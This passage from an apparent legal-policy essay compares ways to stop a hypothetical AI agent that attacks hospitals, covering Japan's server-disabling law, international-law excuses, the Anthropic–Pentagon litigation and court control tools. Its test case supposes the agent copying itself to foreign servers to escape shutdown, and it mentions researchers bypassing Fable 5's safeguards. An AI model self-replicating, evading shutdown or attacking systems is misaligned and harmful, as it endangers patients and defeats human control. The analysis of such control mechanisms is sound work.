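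Innocent people can also share the same machine. The closest equivalent for drones is shared radio spectrum, since jamming a drone can disrupt other communications nearby. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, which represents the American wireless industry, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions. CTIA argues that one departs from the FCC's interpretation of jamming.

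Radio engineers can test a jammer in advance and estimate how far its signal will reach, but police looking at a server from outside usually can't tell which other businesses depend on it. The host probably can, which is a good reason to work through the host where possible.

These other customers are more like people under a falling drone than passengers in a hijacked plane. Shutting down the server does not require the state to kill anyone deliberately, so the German objection based on human dignity would not normally apply. But if one customer uses the server to monitor patients, the shutdown could endanger those patients, and officials would have to weigh that danger against the harm to the hospitals under attack.

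The German argument about uncertainty also depends on who owns or controls the server. The person who rented the server under a false name started the attack and could stop it, so it seems fair for them to bear the risk of a mistaken shutdown. The argument is much weaker if the server belongs to another victim, like the Modal customer in the Hugging Face attack. It is also weaker if the controller is absent, because nobody can respond to a warning.

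### The test case

Section 124n does not cover the agent attacking the hospitals, because the agent is not an aircraft. If the agent were flying a drone over a hospital, federal officials could disable the drone. They could perhaps also disable the agent's server, since an unmanned aircraft system includes the equipment that controls the aircraft. It would be odd if officials could shut down the server immediately when the agent used it to fly a drone near a hospital, but not when the agent used it to corrupt the hospital's patient records.

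If Congress passed an equivalent law for attacks on hospital computers, officials could assess the hospitals and prepare a plan months before any attack, as police can for a fixed site under the drone rule. When the agent attacked, the logs would show current activity from a particular server, which would probably satisfy a credible-threat test. Responders could send a warning to the email address on the rental account, give the renter a few minutes to reply, and then have the hosting company disconnect the server without deleting anything. They could do this within an hour if the company answered quickly, because they would not have to find the renter or go to a judge first.

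In the takeover variant, officials could stop the agent without deciding which company owned it, but the power to destroy it would be hard to justify while both companies claimed ownership.

The new law would be less useful once the agent had copied itself abroad. Congress has exempted the Coast Guard from the criminal laws in the table when it deals with drones outside the United States. But that exemption protects the Coast Guard only from American prosecution. A similar exemption for software, like an American warrant, would give no protection under foreign law.

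## Japan's law on disabling attack servers

Since 1 October 2026, selected police officers and members of the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, may break into a computer that someone is using for a cyberattack and disable the attacker's software. They do not have to know who the attacker is, and the computer can be in another country. This power is similar to the one in the American drone law, which exempts officials from computer crime statutes only when they are dealing with drones.

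### Two laws passed in May 2025

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed two laws on 16 May 2025 to set up what the government calls active cyber defence. One requires infrastructure companies to report attacks, lets the government collect some communications data and creates an independent oversight commission. The other amends 18 existing laws, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*. The power to disable servers comes from the second law's amendments to the laws on police duties and the Self-Defence Forces.

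The government wanted a power it could use against servers abroad. The National Cybersecurity Office (2025), in *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*, an official summary of both laws, reported that 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. Because attackers hide behind chains of hijacked computers, even investigators who start from a Japanese address usually trace the attack to a machine in another country.

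### What the police may do

The head of the National Police Agency designates the officers who may use the power. An officer may use it only after finding traffic or other signs of an actual or suspected cyberattack, and only when action is urgently needed because the attack could otherwise cause grave harm to someone's life, body or property. The officer does not have to identify the attacker.

The officer can order the server's administrator to deal with the problem, or can act directly over the network. To act directly, the officer logs in through a weakness in the server, possibly the one the attacker used, and checks which programs are running. The officer then stops or deletes the harmful ones and may change settings to keep the attacker out.

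Japan's law does not require a judge's warrant to disable an attack server. The blogger Jxck (2026), in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, explains that disabling a server counts as "immediate enforcement", the same kind of police power as taking a knife from someone or entering a house after hearing screams. English police can also enter premises without a warrant to save life, but Japan has extended this kind of power to remote access.

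*「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi, 2025), an analysis for the Defence Ministry's research institute, quotes a government answer in the Diet that officers would take only the minimum steps necessary. The government did not expect them to damage a server or seriously affect its normal work. That may be hard to guarantee, because an attacker's server can also be running someone else's legitimate service. Yamaguchi reports that when US Cyber Command hacked Islamic State's online accounts, it had to show it could hit only the group's data, because civilians' data was on the same servers.

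### Approval before and after

Officers normally need the oversight commission's approval before they act. Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program* calls it the Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Committee in English. The government set it up in April 2026, six months before the power took effect. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both houses of the Diet.

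If special circumstances leave no time to seek approval, officers may act first but must notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission can then issue a recommendation, but this cannot restore a program that officers have deleted. If officers act first in most cases, the commission will mainly review actions already taken. The House of Representatives made it easier to see how often officers act first by requiring the commission to report to the Diet the numbers of requests, approvals and after-the-fact notifications.

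The server's administrator must also receive notice, according to Yamaguchi. A standing commission that sees every operation is better able to notice a pattern of mistakes than judges who consider one warrant at a time, as they did in the FBI's botnet cases.

Stricter rules apply unless officers have good reason to think the server is in Japan, so a server whose location is unknown counts as foreign. Under these rules, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law allows the operation. The National Cybersecurity Office lists an exception for urgent cases to the requirement for the commission's approval, but not to the requirement to consult the foreign minister.

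### How the police and the military divide the work

The police handle most attacks, including those by criminal groups. The Self-Defence Forces can join them when the prime minister orders it.

| | Police | Self-Defence Forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who they protect | Anyone at risk of grave harm to life, body or property | Important computers of government, infrastructure companies and some defence firms |
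| Whose attacks | Anyone's | Especially organised and planned attacks by someone outside Japan |
| Reason to act | Urgent need | Serious danger to national security, and a need for the military's special skills or information |
| Who sets it in motion | Designated officers, under a police chief's command | The prime minister, if the body that oversees the police asks or agrees |

Japan gives its military a role in disabling attack servers in peacetime, but military personnel must always work alongside the police and need the same approvals. Personnel who guard the computers of the Self-Defence Forces or of American forces in Japan can use a similar power without an order from the prime minister. In Germany, the Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft made it difficult to give the armed forces such a role at home.

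### In force, with no confirmed use

The power to disable servers took effect on 1 October 2026, together with the reporting duties for infrastructure companies. The government's powers to collect communications data start on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then the police have to find attack servers by other means, such as victims' reports and information from foreign governments.

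Within weeks, a hacked Japanese company, GMO Internet, asked the government to use the new power for the first time. GMO rents out servers that customers use for automated currency trading. Mynavi News' *能動的サイバー防御とは？* (2026) reports that the attack may have affected up to 26,739 servers. The hackers demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers, according to Stan's *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* (2026). GMO made the request on 24 October, when it also said that it would not pay.

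Two days later Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would choose among all its options, including disabling servers (Jiji Press' *高市首相、能動防御「戦略的に実行」*). Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, would not say whether it had done so in GMO's case, saying the answer would help the attackers. Mynavi News' *【 相次ぐサイバー攻撃 】ＧＭＯが能動的サイバー防御を要請 国、企業、個人はどう備えるか？* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who considered the attack one company's problem and outside the scheme. It also quotes a telecoms executive who compared the government to a hospital receiving a patient with advanced cancer while still training its doctors.

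The unnamed official's view is hard to reconcile with the police power, which covers grave harm to anyone's property. Only the military's power is limited to listed kinds of computer. But a victim has no right to an operation, and the police may have decided that GMO could contain the damage itself by disconnecting servers. By mid-November nobody had publicly confirmed any use of the power.

### The secrecy of communications

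Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications. Critics object mainly to the data collection that starts in 2027. The government will then be able, with the commission's approval but without the consent of the people communicating, to copy traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan. Kyodo's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* calls this a partial restriction of the constitutional right and raises the question of how to stop the government from overusing the power.

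Kihara replied that the government would analyse only "mechanical data", under the independent commission's supervision, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*. Mechanical data means information such as internet addresses and the commands that attackers send to hijacked machines. Software will pick out the data relevant to an attack and delete the rest before any person sees it. Officials may not use the text or subject line of an email. The law also excludes traffic that stays within Japan, and the House of Representatives added a clause limiting officials to the minimum necessary.

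The reply deals better with the content of messages than with records of which addresses contacted each other. Those records can reveal a lot about people, and the software has to take in everyone's traffic before it can sort it. The limits may also change, as Jxck quotes a minister saying in November 2026 that some in the governing parties want to include domestic traffic.

Disabling a server does not require mass collection, so the police power to do so could survive even if a court struck down the collection power. An officer who accesses a server might still come across other people's messages.

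### Whether entering a foreign server breaches sovereignty

States must respect one another's sovereignty, and police work in another country without its consent normally breaches that duty. It is disputed whether this is also true of an officer in Tokyo who logs in to a server abroad. Yamaguchi sets out several of the positions:

- Germany and Canada hold that a cyber operation with negligible effects does not breach sovereignty.
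- The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state as a breach, however slight the effects.
- China's position is that unauthorised penetration of networks in its territory can be a breach.
- Japan has said that an operation that damages critical infrastructure, or stops it working, can breach sovereignty. Yamaguchi takes this to mean that Japan judges operations by their effects.

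Britain is even more permissive. Since 2018 its government has held that sovereignty imposes no rule on cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

Japanese officers who stop one malicious program on a rented server probably breach no international law on the German view, but on the African Union's view they breach it as soon as they log in. Some state practice supports the more permissive view. According to the National Cybersecurity Office, Canada has disabled attackers' servers abroad since 2019 to stop them stealing from government networks. However, such operations are usually secret, and a state cannot object to one it doesn't know about.

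If an operation abroad does breach sovereignty, the Japanese government plans to rely on a recognised excuse, and it gives necessity as the main example. Its case does not depend on the permissive view.

### Countermeasures need a responsible state

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes against another state to make it stop or repair a wrong. If a foreign intelligence service used a server in its own country to shut down Japanese power stations, Japan could break into that server as a countermeasure, as long as its response was proportionate.

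The victim has to show that a state committed the wrong, by tracing the attack to a person or group and then connecting them to a government. Criminals acting for themselves do not breach another country's sovereignty, because only states have a duty to respect it. Investigators may also blame the wrong group if the attackers imitate somebody else's methods, and a state that retaliates against a country that was not responsible commits a wrong itself.

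Some governments argue for a way around this, based on a duty that lawyers call due diligence. A state would breach this duty if it knew of an attack coming from its territory and did not take reasonable steps to stop it, whoever the attacker was. The victim could then take countermeasures against that state. But a state will rarely know about a server rented that morning. States also disagree about whether the duty applies to cyberattacks at all.

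Countermeasures are poorly suited to prevention too, because they respond to a wrong that has already happened. The Japanese law also lets officers act before an attack does any damage.

### Necessity and its conditions

A state can invoke necessity even if no one has done wrong, so it can apply when the operator is unknown. A typical case is a ship leaking oil near another country's coast. The state must meet every condition in Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely treat Article 25 as a statement of customary law.

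1. **An essential interest.** The state must be protecting something like its people's lives or its basic functions. Infrastructure that people's lives depend on would normally qualify.
2. **A grave and imminent peril.** The Dutch government has said that mere inconvenience is not enough, and gives a complete loss of internet access or a severe shock to the financial markets as examples that could be. Germany and the Czech Republic accept that a loss of critical infrastructure can qualify without physical damage.
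3. **The only way.** If another lawful method would work, the plea fails, even if that method costs more or is less convenient.
4. **No serious harm to others' essential interests.** The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community.
5. **No rule excluding the plea.** Some obligations, such as certain rules of the law of war, do not allow necessity as an excuse.
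6. **No contribution to the danger.** A state cannot rely on a situation it helped to bring about. Yamaguchi thinks the contribution must be substantial, but that a state which left a well-known flaw unpatched would face criticism.

Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage it caused.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these conditions strictly in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams together on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, arguing that the dams would endanger the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that these were essential interests, but rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped cause the situation.

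The judges said that necessity can be accepted only "on an exceptional basis", and that the state relying on it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. They also said that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain to happen, but an attack that somebody might launch is not certain.

The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017), a study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, adopts much the same test. Rule 26 allows a state to act against a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest if that is the only way to protect the interest. The danger need not come from a state, and the experts accepted that the rule may apply even when the origin of an attack is unclear. The manual isn't binding, but governments often refer to it.

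Germany has said that necessity may allow active responses to malicious cyber operations when the conditions for self-defence or countermeasures are not met. Japan's expert panel reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Yamaguchi quotes its view that necessity would be easier to invoke in practice, because Japan would not have to prove that another state had already broken international law. Necessity does avoid the problem of attribution, but Japan would still have to show that its response was the only way to safeguard an essential interest, which Yamaguchi notes is hard to prove.

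### A rare excuse or a standing programme

Japan has trained officers, appointed a commission and written operating guidelines for disabling attack servers. When the servers are abroad, the legality of disabling them may depend on the plea of necessity, which the International Court of Justice calls exceptional. Lawyers have long warned that states can abuse this plea because it relies so much on the judgment of the state making it. A government that broke into foreign servers every month and pleaded necessity each time would in effect be claiming a permission that other states had not given it. Those states could also ask why, with years to prepare, it had not arranged for their own police to disconnect the servers.

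However, preparation is not itself a breach, and preparing for an emergency does not make it less real. The statute gives officers authority under Japanese law, and the foreign minister must still consider each operation abroad. Yamaguchi argues that advance plans would help Japan show that it had considered milder steps, such as blocking traffic or asking for legal assistance. Plans also record what officials knew at the time, which makes it harder to condemn them in hindsight.

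A state can probably run a permanent programme of such operations, but it must justify each one separately. An attack that is already disabling hospitals could justify an entry. Much of what the programme is for would be harder to defend. The government has told the Diet that officers might act against an infected device that has done nothing yet, if it regularly contacts the attackers' server and the attackers could launch an attack at any moment. Yamaguchi thinks this could count as imminent, but on the World Court's reasoning the mere possibility of an attack is not enough. Japan might have to argue instead that such an operation did not breach sovereignty.

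Secrecy makes the excuse harder to test. Yamaguchi recommends that Japan publish its reasons and legal assessment when it acts against a foreign state's agencies. The government has so far declined even to say whether it acted for GMO. The commission's figures will show how often officers used the power, but another state would need to know about a particular operation to challenge it.

### The copy abroad

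Suppose the hospitals in the test case are Japanese, and the agent has copied itself to a rented server in another country. The attack threatens patients' lives, so the conditions for police action would be easy to meet. National officers could act without the commission's approval if there was no time to get it, but they would still have to consult the foreign minister. The consultation might take minutes if the minister's staff were on call and already had a plan for attacks on hospitals. American authorities have no equivalent statute, and their warrants do not apply abroad, but they would face the same questions of international law.

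Whether the intervention breaches sovereignty, and so needs an excuse, depends on where the copy went. Freezing one program in Germany might have too little effect to be a breach, but the government of an African Union country would probably treat the login itself as one. An agent that picks its next host by price could therefore change the legal position without anyone intending it.

Countermeasures are no use in the first hour, because whoever is using the false name could be a criminal or a foreign spy, and the country where the copy now runs has had no chance to learn about it. Necessity is a more promising justification, since the hospitals are an essential interest and are already in peril. Freezing the agent would probably not harm an essential interest of the other country, unless the same server also runs something like a clinic's patient monitoring.

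The main dispute would be whether entering the server was the only way to stop the attack. The hospitals can block the server's address at their own firewalls, and the foreign host can disconnect the server without breaching sovereignty, because the equipment is its own. The police would have to try both, or have good reason to think that neither would work in time. If the host cannot be reached and the agent keeps attacking from new addresses, entering the server may be the only way left. Freezing the agent would then be easier to justify than deleting it, because the excuse covers only what the danger requires.

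The plea is weaker if the state helped cause the danger. If the agent had escaped from a Japanese laboratory and officials had ignored warnings about it, the other country could argue that Japan contributed to the emergency. A private hospital's failure to install an update is less clearly the state's fault.

In the takeover variant, if either company can still switch off the copy, a court order is enough, so breaking into a foreign server is not the only way to stop it. If neither company can, or if the controller is absent, necessity applies much as it does when the renter is unknown, because it does not depend on who is in charge.

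If the agent copies itself to servers in five countries, the Japanese police would have to justify entering each server separately under international law, and some of those countries might have stopped the copies on their territory themselves if asked.

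## Anthropic and the Pentagon: disputed control of a model

Japanese officers can disable a server without finding out whose it is. Officials should seldom need such a power when two known parties claim the right to direct the same system, because a court can summon both. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, have been in court since March 2026 over the military's use of Claude. Judges have ruled on whether the department could blacklist Anthropic, but not on who has final authority over a model already in use.

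### What each side claimed

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

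Anthropic claimed the right to set the terms on which it supplies its model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

The department held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier cannot add to those limits. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, making the broader claim that "operational control" belongs to the President and the department.

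Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence of any demand beyond the two limits. Michael based his claim on a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. A military has good reason not to want to depend on a phone call to a supplier, but the department could have avoided the call by using another product for the two restricted uses.

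### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered in sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems, and cannot see what users type. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before accepting.

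This evidence comes from Anthropic, but the government offered nothing to contradict it and later told the court that real-time access was not its true concern. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

The department could direct and stop the model in practice but had promised not to use it in two ways. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that promise and could not directly see whether the department was keeping it. If a deployed Claude Gov model had started causing harm, a court order requiring Anthropic to shut it down would have achieved nothing, so the order would have had to go to the department or its contractors. Anthropic does have safeguards in the commercial version that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene.

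### One company, two statutes

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The department has since conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

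The formal designation followed on 3 March under two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the results conflict.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
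| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Interim ruling | Injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued | Stay refused on 8 April, 28 days after Anthropic asked |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the department violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

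The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but decided that § 4713 does not require one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the word covers only deceptive or subversive acts because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Her reading seems better because the majority's would cover almost any supplier that enforces its terms.

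Because of this breadth, a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying could now count as a risk, according to the National Law Review. A developer that kept the power to stop its own model, as a safety regulator might want, could therefore be easier to exclude from government work.

The courts also disagreed about whether the department had to give Anthropic a hearing before acting. Lin held that it did, because nothing was urgent. Her example of real urgency was "asset flight", where a suspect could move money before it is frozen. The D.C. Circuit thought a later hearing was enough, given the need to act quickly. An AI agent that can copy itself abroad within an hour is much more like the suspect's money than like Claude Gov, so officials could probably stop it before a hearing even on Lin's stricter view.

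The two interim rulings protected Anthropic only in part. Lin's injunction restored the position of 27 February but did not require the department to buy anything. Breaking Defense reported the Pentagon's response in *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The § 4713 designation was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit left it in place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict.

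On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. A separate government order against Anthropic's models, issued in June, raises different issues.

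Both courts accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, so the two sides can in practice resolve the dispute by ending their business relationship. This works when the customer can buy another model, but not when two parties claim the same one.

### Nexperia: temporary control by court order

The case of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how a court can take control away from an owner while the owner's rights are still in dispute, though it does not involve AI. Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese firm whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

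On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers give companies binding instructions to keep essential goods available in an emergency. For up to a year, he could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions if they threatened its future in Europe. He did not take the company's shares, and production could continue.

The next day Nexperia's own managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. The chamber suspended Zhang the same day. On 7 October, after a hearing, it confirmed the suspension, put the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator and ordered the appointment of an extra director with a deciding vote.

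Dutch law allows such measures if there are well-founded reasons to doubt that a company is being run properly. The chamber does not have to find wrongdoing first, but the measures can last no longer than the proceedings. It can make a finding of mismanagement and impose lasting measures only after an investigation.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, after China had blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and car makers had begun to run short of them. Wingtech and China's commerce ministry objected that he had not withdrawn it. The court's measures stayed in force, and on 11 February 2026 the chamber ordered an investigation. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* lists the chamber's reasons, including a badly handled conflict of interest and signs that Zhang had changed strategy because of coming sanctions without consulting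 internally.

The chamber had much less success in China. Nexperia's head office complained that its Chinese unit was ignoring instructions, while the unit complained that head office had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. In November 2026 the chamber told Wingtech to stay out of Nexperia's daily business and drop certain claims in a Chinese court, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reported. Penalties for disobeying can reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

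The temporary arrangement has lasted more than 13 months. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials will seek buyers for a majority or minority stake. They may have good commercial reasons for selling, but a sale would be hard to undo if Wingtech won.

### Tools for holding matters steady

An interim injunction is a court order that sets out what the parties must or must not do until the court decides the case. American judges consider whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, where the balance of hardship lies and what the public interest requires. English judges usually require only a serious question to be tried, rather than a likely win, and then consider whether money could repair the harm and which course carries the lower risk of injustice.

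An injunction works badly when somebody has to keep making decisions. In that case, a court can appoint a receiver, an independent person who takes charge of property or a business. American federal courts treat this as a drastic step and look at whether the property is in real danger of being lost and whether a milder remedy is available. English courts can appoint a receiver where it is "just and convenient". Appointing a temporary director, as at Nexperia, leaves the company in place but changes who can outvote whom on its board.

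| Tool | Time to obtain |
|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order (US) | Hours to days; one day in Coreflood |
| Preliminary injunction (US) | Usually weeks; 17 days for Anthropic |
| Receiver | Usually days to weeks, sooner in an emergency |
| Temporary director (Netherlands) | Six days from request to order at Nexperia |

Delaware's Court of Chancery has a procedure well suited to contested takeovers, in which it can quickly decide who a company's rightful directors are. The decision can still take weeks or months, but the court often issues a "status quo order" that names who runs the company in the meantime and forbids unusual transactions, so employees know from the start whose instructions to follow.

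### When a host receives opposite instructions

When two parties claim an AI system, its host should avoid doing anything that cannot be undone. If the system is harming nobody, that normally means leaving it alone, preserving a copy and telling both claimants that the host will act on a court order or a joint instruction. If the system is attacking someone, the host should disconnect it and keep the disk. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a server that endangers others, regardless of which claimant owns its contents.

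The host can also bring the dispute to court itself. In an American procedure called interpleader, a person who holds property claimed by others can hand it to the court, or post a bond, and leave the claimants to argue over who gets it. Under the federal statute, the property must be worth at least $500 and at least two claimants must come from different states. The judge can forbid the claimants from suing over the property in other American courts. England has a similar procedure called a stakeholder application.

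Interpleader was designed for things like insurance money and shares. To apply it to a stored agent, a judge would have to accept that the agent is property, and would probably let the host keep a sealed copy instead of delivering it. The procedure won't excuse a mistake the host has already made, such as deleting the agent at one claimant's request.

### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 says Claude should take instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users, generally giving Anthropic the most trust and users the least. It also says that if Claude has strong evidence that this chain of authority is compromised, for example because someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive. It should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, copy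 itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes.

This is a sensible default for a model under unauthorised control. A passive model does less damage while people settle who owns it, and one that accepts shutdown doesn't obstruct a court officer. But the default depends on training, which may fail, and on the model's ability to recognise a theft from inside a conversation. Anthropic has also said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

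It also doesn't settle anyone's rights. Anthropic wrote the list and put itself at the top, so the list can't serve as a neutral rule in a dispute between Anthropic and a customer. A court would decide from contracts, statutes and property law, and neither claimant would lose its rights because the model had stopped answering. In a contested takeover, both claimants may have plausible documents, and there may be no sign of theft. A model that goes passive could also create a new dispute. A customer in the Pentagon's position would see a model trained to withdraw its help as one more restriction built in by the supplier. The D.C. Circuit has held that such restrictions can justify excluding the supplier.

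### The takeover variant

In the takeover variant of the test case, the agent is attacking hospitals, so the host should disconnect the server in the first hour and preserve the disk. The developer's engineers, who presumably still have the passwords, could also stop the agent. If the agent uses another company's model over the internet, that company may be able to cut off its access too. Anthropic could do this for a customer of its commercial service, but not for a copy installed on the Pentagon's systems.

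By the next day, a judge could issue a restraining order against both claimants, the developer and the host. It should forbid anyone to restart, delete or move the agent, and cover every known copy and account. Lin's injunction shows why the wording matters. It did not cover one designation, so the department could carry on under that one.

The hospitals are better placed than either claimant to ask for the order, because they would only need to show that the attack is probably unlawful and that patients are at risk, whoever owns the agent. A claimant would have to show that it will probably win the ownership dispute, which may be evenly balanced. Federal courts normally require the applicant to post security, which would compensate the rightful owner if the order proved wrong. A judge might set a low amount for a hospital.

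A receiver is not needed if the agent can stay off. One becomes useful if someone has to hold the passwords, pay for storage or help the hospitals work out which records the agent changed. The judge should bar the receiver from selling or deleting the agent without permission. The judge should also set a date for reviewing the arrangement, because Nexperia's temporary measures have lasted more than a year.

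An order against the two companies also covers a copy abroad if one of them can switch it off and has something to lose in the United States. If a foreign subsidiary holds the copy and sides with the other claimant, the hospitals could end up in the position Nexperia's head office is in now, with a court order that the people running the machines ignore.

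## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and review by courts

In June 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Anthropic was known to control the models and obeyed within hours, so the government didn't have to find or coerce a controller. The difficulty was whether a court could review the order in time. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on it.

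### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which were smaller AI systems that screened requests and sent risky ones to a weaker model.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

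The written order arrived later, at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

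Access returned in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In his letter he credited Anthropic with addressing the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

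### Was there an emergency?

The government feared that foreign intelligence services could use the models to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. An exploit can't be recalled once a hostile government has it, which is a strong reason to act quickly. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, set out the argument that officials who believe a bypass exists should stop the export first and settle the technical questions later (Loveless, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). Officials also complained that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

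Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave users nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique made Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and two from OpenAI, and all of them produced the same demonstration. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

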